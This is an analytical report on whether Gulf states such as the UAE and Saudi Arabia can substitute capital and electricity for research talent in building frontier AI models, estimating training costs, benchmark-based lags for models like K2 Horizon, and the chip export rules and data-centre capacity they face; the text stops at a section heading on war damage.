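# Can Capital and Power Substitute for Research Talent in Building Frontier AI?

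## What a frontier model requires and which states are trying to build one

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A handful of companies build the leading ones, most of them American, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several governments want one built in their own country. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have very large state investment funds, cheap energy and a growing supply of specialised AI chips, but few AI researchers of their own. A government in that position can buy chips and build power plants within a few years. Whether it can then build the world's best model depends on what inputs the model requires and how far a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of another.

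### How developers make a frontier model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set in stages. In pre-training, a program has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters after every error. The resulting model can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training makes it useful. In reinforcement learning, the most demanding part of post-training, the model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

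The unit for all this calculation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or one multiplication. The final training run is the run that produces the version a company releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, excludes from that term the trial runs that prepare for it. To turn FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula:

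cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price of one chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training, and a price of $1.50 to $3 for a chip-hour. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chip, which peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, would take some 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in 47 days. The cost rises to about $560 million with the worst assumptions in both ranges and falls to about $120 million with the best. Better engineering raises utilisation, so skilled people affect the cost of even the raw computation.

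The final run is also the smaller part of the expense. Before it, developers test ideas at small and medium scale, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. This work uses research compute, the computing power for experiments rather than for the final run or serving users. Denain and Wu compared three companies for which they could estimate both total research and development (R&D) compute and the share used for final runs.

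| Developer | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (China) | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (China) | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The estimates have wide margins and cover only compute, not salaries. They still show that becoming a frontier developer costs far more than the final training run, which is often mistaken for the full price. For OpenAI in 2024, the final run was about a tenth of the estimated total, and including salaries would make that share smaller.

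More compute does not automatically lead to a larger final training run. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's projected R&D spending on compute had risen from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that scaling up post-training would have taken more time and compute than the market allowed, and that OpenAI would probably return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively. Even the best-funded developer had to learn by experiment how to use its chips.

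### What money buys quickly and what it buys slowly

In December 2025 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a partnership between the United States and the Gulf states, listed the requirements for training frontier models: advanced chips, data centres, reliable energy, capital, technical talent and physical network connections. It concluded that "missing any piece eliminates a country from serious competition". Training also requires data and algorithms, and a rich state can acquire some of these requirements much more easily than others.

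Capital is the Gulf's obvious strength, but its spending looks smaller beside that of the leading AI developers. Bilal Baloch, a partner at an Abu Dhabi venture fund, wrote in a 2026 commentary for the Atlantic Council that Gulf sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The Gulf funds also have other demands on their money. Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* that a Saudi state fund now wants its companies to rely less on public money.

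Electricity is even easier to obtain. By the Middle East Institute's figures, the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council generated about 756 terawatt-hours in 2023. They also hold about a fifth of the world's natural gas reserves. A data centre drawing one gigawatt continuously for a year would use just under nine terawatt-hours, a little over 1 per cent of the six states' 2023 output.

Buying the best chips takes permission from Washington as well as money, because they are American designs and the US controls their export. Owning many chips is also not enough to make anyone a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most AI computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or runs the systems that choose what people see on social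 media.

Money can buy some of the data a frontier model needs. Developers can license text, pay specialists to write and grade examples, or use compute to generate synthetic data. But they cannot quickly buy text that nobody has written. Arabic, for example, makes up roughly 0.6 per cent of the training data of leading language models, though it has more than 400 million native speakers, according to Baloch's Atlantic Council commentary.

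Algorithms, the methods that make training work, are partly public. Researchers publish papers, and some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Fully open models also come with their training data and code. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which release their leading models in neither form. Their newest methods therefore stay inside the company until someone publishes, leaks or reinvents them. Other developers can get around this through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with its model Claude for this purpose. Denain and Wu cite this as one possible reason why MiniMax could devote a larger share of its compute to final runs.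 Z.ai's share, which is close to OpenAI's, does not fit this explanation.

A frontier model also requires experienced researchers. A state can hire an individual researcher in a few months if it pays enough, but it needs much longer to assemble several hundred who have trained large models before and work well together, and longer still to educate its own. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a study that Google supported, reports that a Stanford index ranks the UAE 22nd of 24 for concentration of AI talent, and that expatriates make up 89 per cent of the country's population. The UAE has long experience of importing the workforce it needs, but it depends on those people choosing to stay.

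### The candidates

The UAE has the most developers, all of which are based in Abu Dhabi and draw on its government. G42 is a holding company for AI businesses, backed by Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds. It is best understood as a builder of infrastructure and a partner of American companies, because its largest project is a data-centre cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Hancock relays a Bloomberg report that G42 has held preliminary talks with US companies about selling them a majority stake.

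The Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is the nearest thing in the country to a frontier laboratory. According to MBZUAI (2026), the institute was founded in May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, which lets it employ researchers who do not want to move to the Gulf. In September 2026 it released K2 Horizon, a family of six fully open models. The institute designed the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, to compete with leading open-weight models, which are weaker than the best closed models.

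The Technology Innovation Institute, an older and separate organisation, is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council and makes the Falcon models. According to Perrigo (2024), an international team of 25 computer scientists finished a model for the council in 2023, training it on 4,000 chips at a cost of several million dollars. The institute's recent work leans towards Arabic. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) reported that it announced three models in October 2026, including "Falcon Emirati".

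Saudi Arabia has concentrated its effort in one company, Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it on 12 May 2025. In its first 16 months, Humain announced data centres with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others, an office computer, a chat application and a sponsorship of the football club Al-Nassr (Arab News, *From launch to IPO*). The chat application runs on a 34-billion-parameter version of Humain's own language model, Allam. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the team that built Allam had 40 researchers with doctorates, all working inside the kingdom (Ismail, 2025, *Humain to launch ALLaM, 1st fully locally-built Arabic AI Model*). Humain also invested $3 billion in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and later exchanged that stake for shares in SpaceX. Buying part of a frontier developer is much quicker than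 building one, but it doesn't bring the developer's researchers or model to Saudi Arabia.

Qatar started later, when its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, set up a subsidiary named Qai. Qai's first public deal was a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the asset manager Brookfield (2025). According to Semafor's *Qatar launches $20B AI push to compete with Saudi, UAE* (2025), Qai's mandate is to build the platforms and systems that will speed up the use of AI across the country, and the fund has also invested in Anthropic. Qatar has its own Arabic-language model, Fanar, but little in Qai's stated purpose suggests that it is trying to compete at the frontier.

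Other governments with AI ambitions start with different resources. South Korea makes most of the advanced memory that AI chips need and has a deep pool of engineers. Japan has capital and industrial research but imports most of its energy. France has plentiful nuclear power and Mistral, a private developer whose founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. India has far more engineers than the Gulf but much less capital per engineer. By the Middle East Institute's count, its public programme had deployed the equivalent of about 38,000 GPUs. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's G42 has also agreed to deploy an AI supercomputer in India. The pressing need in these countries is often for more chips and money for the people they have, whereas in the Gulf it is for more people.

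### What the Gulf states want from AI

Economic diversification is the oldest motive, since oil and gas revenues will not last indefinitely. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* (Allen, Adamson and colleagues, 2025) describes the UAE's spending as an enormous bet on AI to diversify its economy and make it a technology hub. The UAE's 2017 national strategy projected that AI would add 335 billion dirhams, about $91 billion, to the economy. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, now speaks of AI services as a possible export, but the company's announcement of the campus behind this plan names no overseas customers and forecasts no export revenue, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Saudi Arabia places Humain under Vision 2030, its own diversification plan. *HumAIn* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, puts the Public Investment Fund's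 allocation to AI ventures at more than $40 billion.

Governments in the region also worry about depending on models that another state can switch off. Baloch's Atlantic Council commentary gives the example of June 2026, when US export controls on Anthropic led the company to disable its two most capable models worldwide. Qatar's prime minister has described Qai in similar terms, as a provider of sovereign infrastructure and software (Government Communications Office, *Prime Minister Inaugurates Web Summit Qatar 2026*). The weakness of foreign models in Arabic is a cultural reason to build local ones, and it explains projects such as Jais 3, a set of models that MBZUAI and the company Inception 42 released in October 2026 for the many spoken and written varieties of the language (Al-Ittihad, *"جامعة محمد بن زايد للذكاء الاصطناعي" و"إنسبشن 42" تطلقان نماذج "جيس 3"*, 2026). Prestige is another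 motive. According to Perrigo, Abu Dhabi gave its 2023 model away free partly because a good model would help the country's reputation.

Few of these aims require the best model in the world. A country well behind the frontier can still have a good Arabic model, a profitable data-centre industry and a domestic fallback against foreign export controls. Amin's stated goal is for Saudi Arabia to rank third in AI infrastructure, after the United States and China. But Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, said in 2019 that whoever leads in AI will lead the future, so the larger ambition exists. Still, a government that can meet most of its goals more cheaply may never make a full-scale attempt, and how likely it is to try is a separate question from how likely it would be to succeed.

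### Two simple views

One school of thought expects compute to decide whether a state that tries to build a frontier model succeeds. On this view, AI methods soon spread through papers, rumours and staff who change jobs, but only those who own or rent the machines can run more experiments and larger training runs. A state with as much compute as the leading developers would therefore catch up with them, since it could hire a competent team to use it. The Middle East Institute comes close to this view when it predicts that compute will define power relationships in this century as oil did in the last, though its own list of requirements includes talent. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* offers some support. It reports that having less compute makes it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users, and that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year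 than MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

The other school expects talent to be the deciding factor. Its proponents argue that anyone with enough money and an export licence can buy chips, but few people can judge which of a hundred plausible experiments is worth running on them, or work out why a large run has gone wrong. Imran Zualkernan, who heads the computer science department at the American University of Sharjah, named "talent depth, research quality, and commercialization" as the region's main gaps in Fast Company Middle East's *Can the Gulf become an AI builder, not just a buyer?*. In the same article, Chiara Spina of the business school INSEAD said the shortage is of experienced practitioners who can connect research with large-scale deployment. Proponents can also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. They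 would expect a state with chips and few researchers to end up with data centres that run models designed elsewhere.

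## Define the outcome and measure the gap today

Few of the people who argue over whether compute or talent decides if a state can "reach the frontier" say what would count as reaching it. When Abu Dhabi's Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Horizon in September 2026, its parent university MBZUAI announced that the launch "cements the UAE's leadership in building frontier-grade AI systems". The institute's own results showed a Chinese open-weight model beating K2 Horizon on most tests. Because there is no agreed threshold for "frontier-grade", a forecaster who had predicted that the UAE would get there and one who had predicted that it wouldn't could both claim to have been right.

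### Five outcomes and a test for each

People describe five different positions that a compute-rich state could reach as being "at the frontier". The tests below share a deadline of 31 December 2030, which a forecaster can move without changing anything else. They rely mainly on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks into one score.

| Outcome | Test | Who counts as the developer |
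|---|---|---|
| Leading | The lab's model ranks first on both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for 30 days in a row | The state-backed lab |
| Parity | The lab releases a model whose ECI score the world's best model first reached no more than three months earlier | The state-backed lab |
| Fast follower | Two successive flagship models each arrive three to six months after the world's best model first reached their ECI score | The state-backed lab |
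| Host | A foreign company runs a model that passes the parity test on at least one gigawatt of data centres in the country | The foreign company |
| Part-owner | The state or its fund holds a disclosed minority stake in a company whose model passes the parity test | That company |

Measurement error can determine which model ranks first. In Epoch AI's table of scores, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7, and the 90 per cent confidence interval around each is about six points wide. Requiring a month at the top of two indices guards against such false leads. The six-month limit for a fast follower reflects how closely some developers already trail. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days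 behind.

A model's developer is the organisation whose staff ran the pre-training and which can decide whether to release the weights. K2 Horizon counts as Emirati under this rule even though the institute that developed it also has researchers in Silicon Valley and Paris. Requiring most of the team to live in the UAE would make this a question about migration, and the answer might change. A lab that adapts another organisation's model does not become its developer. If a government buys control of a frontier company, only models whose pre-training starts after the purchase count as that country's. Otherwise the purchase itself would turn an existing American model into a Gulf one.

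Qatar already meets the weakest of these tests, part-ownership, because its sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5 ranked first in Epoch AI's table when it was released in June 2026. Saudi Arabia's case is less clear. Humain holds shares in SpaceX, but SpaceX's Grok 4.5 scored 153.9 in July, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had passed seven months earlier. Abu Dhabi will qualify as a host if OpenAI runs its leading models on enough of the cluster that it and Oracle are to operate there. Anyone who counts these outcomes as "reaching the frontier" should put the probability close to one, whatever they think of the Gulf's researchers.

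### How the two indices work

Epoch AI builds the ECI from 41 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. No model has taken all of them, so Epoch AI fits one statistical model to all the results together. It estimates a capability C for each AI model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Many models have been tested on both an older, easier benchmark and a newer, harder one, so the fit puts both benchmarks on a common scale. A forecaster can then compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

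The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and it scores only models with at least four benchmark results. Each new result can shift the whole fit slightly. One Epoch AI table gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and another gives it 154.6, a difference equal to about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. Scores should therefore be compared only within a single table.

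Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, scores models with a weighted average. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The company runs every model under the same conditions, which makes the scores easy to compare on any given day. The evaluations are mainly in English, so a model gains nothing for good Arabic.

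Scores from different versions of the average cannot be compared, because it has no built-in link between old and new tests. When models master an evaluation, Artificial Analysis replaces it with a harder one, and scores tend to fall. Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.2 on 4 September, one day after K2 Horizon's release. It dropped a science test that models had saturated, added long office projects and doubled the weight of private test questions to 40 per cent to make gaming harder. Raschka (2026), who keeps dated copies of the scores, recorded version 4.3.2 for 24 October and version 5.0 for the start of November.

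### Turning points into months

There are two ways to turn a score into a lag. One divides the gap by the speed of the frontier. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These are models that work through a problem at length before answering. For a gap of G points:

lag in months = 12 × G ÷ 14

At a rate of about 14 points a year, a gap of 3.5 points equals three months of progress and a gap of 7 points equals six. This conversion depends on that rate holding. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same gap would equal more than twice as many months.

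The other method uses dates and needs no assumption about speed. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the analyst yaroslavvb, applies it to the Artificial Analysis index. A model's lag is the time between its release and the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The analyst notes that the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A short lag can therefore go with a sizeable gap in capability.

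The choice of index matters as much as the choice of method. GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 on the ECI. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass that score, in November 2025, so the lag is seven months, twice the figure from Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models seem to optimise harder for benchmarks, so even seven months could be too short. If a forecast question doesn't name its index, people could reach answers this far apart.

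### Gulf models before K2 Horizon

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi was the first to attract wide notice, with its Falcon models of 2023. The largest, Falcon-180B, was released in September 2023 and scores 111.7 in Epoch AI's table. GPT-4, released six months earlier, scores 126.2. Meta's Llama 2-70B, an open-weight model less than half the size of Falcon-180B, came out in July and scores 113.6. The next Falcon generation fell further behind. Falcon 2 11B, a deliberately small model with 11 billion parameters, scored 109.1 in May 2024, a level that a Meta model had reached in February 2023.

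The first Jais models, also from 2023, had a different aim. According to *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on their successor, they mixed Arabic with English and computer code and had up to 30 billion parameters, and Jais 2 later reached 70 billion. Epoch AI's table includes no Jais models, and Falcon is the only Gulf series in it.

In December 2025 the Institute of Foundation Models published K2-V2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on about 12 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The team called it the strongest fully open model, and *K2-V2* (2025) reports that it outperformed Qwen2.5-72B and approached Qwen3-235B, both from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B was then 15 months old, and the original version of Qwen3-235B was eight months old. They score 129.1 and 139.6 in Epoch AI's table. If K2-V2 belongs between them, closed models had reached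 its level between June and December 2024, so it was 12 to 18 months behind at release. Artificial Analysis' *K2-V2* page now marks the model as deprecated and shows no score for it on the current index. Before K2 Horizon, the institute also released two reasoning models, K2-Think and K2 Think V2, which MBZUAI presents as steps towards full openness.

### K2 Horizon

K2 Horizon is the strongest model any Gulf state has built. The flagship is a mixture-of-experts model, which stores 375 billion parameters in specialised blocks but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, so it takes much less compute to run than its size suggests. The institute's engineers pre-trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on 1.9 trillion more of carefully selected text (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). Across the family of six models, about 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens were synthetic.

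In post-training, the engineers first used reinforcement learning to make five specialist copies of the model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, science and following instructions, and merged them into one. They then trained the merged model on 330 billion tokens of worked demonstrations, most of which came from two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. This last step seems to have mattered a great deal, as the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 46.1 to 70.2. Under the developer rule, K2 Horizon is still an Emirati model because the institute did the pre-training, but part of its skill came from elsewhere.

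The engineers compared K2 Horizon with four open-weight models: GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines. It came first on two of the 18 measures and second on eight.

| Benchmark | K2 Horizon | Best of the four open models | Best of three closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified (work across several software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 (GLM-5.2) | 71.6 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
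| SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about a body of code, offline) | 48.4 | 46.4 (GLM-5.2) | no score |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.2 | 77.9 (GLM-5.2) | 80.9 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 (GLM-5.2) | 41.3 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 (GLM-5.2) | 22.9 (GPT-5.6 Terra) |

Expert science is the model's clear weakness, as the engineers acknowledge. Its second place on CritPt overstates its performance, because GLM-5.2 scored more than twice as high.

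The choice of rivals also makes K2 Horizon look stronger. The comparison omits Kimi K3, one of the two models that supplied K2 Horizon's training demonstrations. Kimi K3 came third overall in July, with 57 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time (Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026)). The comparison also omits Qwen 3.8 27B, an Alibaba model with a fourteenth of K2 Horizon's parameters. The blogger Simon Willison reported in August that it scored 52 on the same company's index, one point below GLM-5.2. The three closed models in the comparison are weaker than the leading ones. GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra are weaker versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Sonnet 5 scores almost six points below Claude Opus 5 on the ECI. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the page from which users download the model, advertises "frontier-class agentic performance" that is competitive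 with closed frontier models, by which the institute means these three.

Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, also scored K2 Horizon. In *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, it gave the model 31 in late October, probably on version 4.3.2, against a median of 18 for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. On 15 October it had scored a new Nvidia model at 26 and called it the leading American open-weight model. So K2 Horizon seems to be ahead of every open-weight model that American developers had released by then, which is an achievement for such a young institute.

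This 31 does not show that K2 Horizon is half as good as Claude Opus 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored at 63 in August. The 63 belongs to version 4.1.1, and the company changed its tests at least twice between the two scores. LLMBase's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, a page in a model directory, lists an intelligence score of 37.8 for the same model weights without naming an index or a version.

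### How far behind K2 Horizon is

IFM's comparison allows a sounder estimate because the scores for K2 Horizon and its rivals on the tests in the Artificial Analysis index all follow version 4.1.1. IFM notes on the download page that the rivals' scores come from Artificial Analysis where it had them and otherwise from IFM's own tests. GLM-5.2 beat K2 Horizon on 14 of the 17 measures for which both have scores, including almost everything that counts towards the index, so K2 Horizon must rank below it there. GPT-5.4 had reached GLM-5.2's level by 5 March 2026, and K2 Horizon came out on 3 September, so its lag is roughly six months or more.

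Epoch AI's ECI table predates K2 Horizon but includes the four open-weight rivals. K2 Horizon beat Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scores 143.1, on every measure they share and lost to GLM-5.2, which scores 152.0, on most, so its own score should fall between the two. The first model to pass 143.1 was Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and the first to pass 152.0 was Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so K2 Horizon's lag at release is between nine and 17 months. Dividing the score gap by the 14-point rate gives almost the same range. K2 Horizon also beat Inkling, which scores 148.7, on 13 of 18 measures and MiniMax M3, which scores 147.8, on ten. This suggests a score in the upper half of the score range and a lag of about ten to 13 months.

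| Model | Release | ECI score | When the best models reached it | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 111.7 | March 2023 or earlier | at least 6 months |
| Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | 109.1 | February 2023 or earlier | at least 14 months |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 129 to 140 (inferred) | June to December 2024 | 12 to 18 months |
| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | 143 to 152 (inferred) | March to November 2025 | 9 to 17 months |

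A year is a reasonable single estimate of K2 Horizon's lag. The model misses parity by a wide margin and probably misses the fast-follower test too, since only the Artificial Analysis index allows a lag close to six months. It also trails the leading open-weight models, which have been about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index since January 2026. The lag grows until the institute releases a better model, and as of 5 December 2026 it is between 12 and 20 months.

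There is weak evidence that Abu Dhabi is catching up with the frontier. The midpoint of the inferred ECI range rose by about 13 points in the nine months between K2-V2 and K2 Horizon, while the frontier's trend would give ten or eleven. However, the two models' ranges are wide and their estimated lags overlap. Independent ECI scores for successive models would be much better evidence, and a forecaster should look for those first.

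### Records that do not measure the gap

MBZUAI announced K2 Horizon as the largest fully open release in the history of AI. That may well be true, but few releases are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the formal definition of open-source AI. Companies that want to lead the field rarely publish their data and code, so a record among fully open releases does not measure the gap to the leaders. The earlier claim that K2-V2 was the strongest fully open model has the same problem.

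Comparisons within a size class mislead in a similar way. MBZUAI claims that K2 Horizon's three smallest models have the best results in the world for their sizes, and according to the download page, the flagship matches or beats models up to 2.6 times as large. These results are evidence of efficient engineering, and they matter to someone who wants to run a model on a phone or a single server. But parameter count is a poor guide to capability. In Epoch AI's table, Inkling-Small scores 150.2 and the larger Inkling scores 148.7.

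### Arabic models and the Saudi partnerships

The Gulf labs come closest to the leaders in Arabic. Jais 3 consists of six models that the institute, Inception 42 and the chip company Cerebras adapted from the K2 Horizon family. The team continued pre-training with more Arabic and then repeated the post-training. Because there was not enough natural Arabic text, about 38 per cent of the added material was translated or synthetic Arabic, and about 19 per cent was Arabic web pages and literature. The adaptation raised average scores on Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points, depending on the model's size. In *Jais 3*, the team describes the largest model as competitive with Claude Sonnet 5 in Arabic.

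The team had three AI models check 15 sets of Arabic test questions and removed the 5.3 per cent that all three found faulty, including one whose answer key gave NATO 15 members. Publishing the removed questions lets others check the work, but the developer still chose the tests, the corrections and the rivals for comparison. A lead in Arabic would meet one of the Gulf governments' main aims, but it would not bring any of the outcomes in the table closer, because both indices measure other things.

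Saudi Arabia is further from the frontier. Its own language model, Allam, has an enlarged vocabulary and was trained in Arabic and English, and it has no score in Epoch AI's table. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) reported in September that the kingdom had turned to MiniMax for an Arabic model, and described this as a sign that it is deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing large American partnerships. MiniMax is a capable partner, since its M3 model is about level with K2 Horizon. But if Saudi engineers adapt a model that MiniMax pre-trained, MiniMax remains the developer. The result would count towards a Saudi forecast only if the kingdom's own staff did the pre-training.

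## Work out how much computing power the state can really use

Whether Abu Dhabi's next models can close a gap of about a year depends partly on how much compute the institute can train them on. The UAE and Saudi Arabia announce their data centres in gigawatts (GW) and megawatts (MW), which measure the electricity that a finished site could draw. An announced gigawatt may stand for a building that nobody has started, chips that the US government has not approved or machines that an American company will rent. A forecaster can take these off one at a time:

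compute for the state's lab = planned power × share built and filled with licensed chips × share that foreign tenants do not rent × share of the remainder that goes to the lab

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus, which the presidents of the two countries unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for a 5 GW campus on ten square miles, which G42 will build and several US companies will help run. Nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, close enough to get fast replies from a chatbot. Being close to users hardly matters for training, so the campus will probably spend most of its time running finished models.

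Its first phase is Stargate UAE, the 1 GW cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from September, puts the cost at $30 billion and reports that the first 200 MW are expected in 2026. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, has finished the two buildings for those 200 MW. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and machines before customers use them. Khazna is also due to deliver a 100 MW AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*.

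In early December 2026, 19 months after the unveiling, the campus has buildings for 4 per cent of its planned capacity. If Khazna kept adding 200 MW every 19 months, it would finish the 1 GW phase in 2033. It will probably go faster, because it is already mobilising for the next phase, but a forecast for 2030 should not assume anything close to 5 GW.

Money limits the pace less than it would elsewhere, but it still matters. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 million per megawatt, the whole campus would cost $150 billion. The $23 billion that Gulf sovereign funds put into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025 would not have paid for one gigawatt. MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI, has raised far more since. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports a $49 billion fund and a target of more than $100 billion in assets. The fund could pay for about 1.6 GW if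 MGX spent all of it on data centres, but MGX plans to invest across the whole AI industry.

Electricity looks abundant across the region but less so within the UAE. The full campus, running continuously, would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, compares its consumption at full capacity to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The first 200 MW would add only about 1 per cent to that demand. Power is therefore no obstacle to the next two or three buildings, but the later phases depend on new nuclear, solar and gas plants. Soliman (2025), in the Middle East Institute report *From Crude to Compute*, recommends that the six Gulf states also expand their shared grid.

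### Who may own the chips

The US government decides who in the UAE can receive advanced AI chips, and it relaxed its terms in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published in the Federal Register, moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries. AI chips still require a licence, but approved recipients are exempt.

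| Recipient in the UAE | Terms for advanced AI chips since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed, but the bureau intends to look favourably on applications |
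| Others, including state-owned companies and recipients of government grants | Licence needed, unless the Commerce Secretary adds them to the approved list |

None of the laboratories that train Emirati models appears by name. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to a government council and might count as a government agency. The Institute of Foundation Models is part of a university, and if US officials regard it as a grantee, it will need its own approval. It could apply, and the Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to decide. It could also rent time on G42's machines, but the exemption covers only shipments in which every end user is an approved entity. Lawyers would have to settle whether a lab that rents the chips is an end user.

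If G42 and Core42 have not become US companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply again to keep their approval. This gives a commercial reason for the talks Hancock describes about selling a majority of G42 to American companies. A sale would secure the chips, but it would also give foreigners control of the country's main AI infrastructure company. An Emirati lab would then be renting computing power from an American-owned company in Abu Dhabi, much as it could in Virginia.

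The exemptions came with obligations that Emirati officials had accepted earlier. According to The Straits Times, in return for the chips the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. The institute's engineers have evidently still been able to train K2 Horizon on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models. The two governments also agreed to check the identity of customers on the campus, where the U.S. Department of Commerce describes the compute as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that run the largest cloud data centres. The campus is not intended for Emirati use, but Core42 sells cloud services and could qualify as an approved provider.

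### War damage and the redesign

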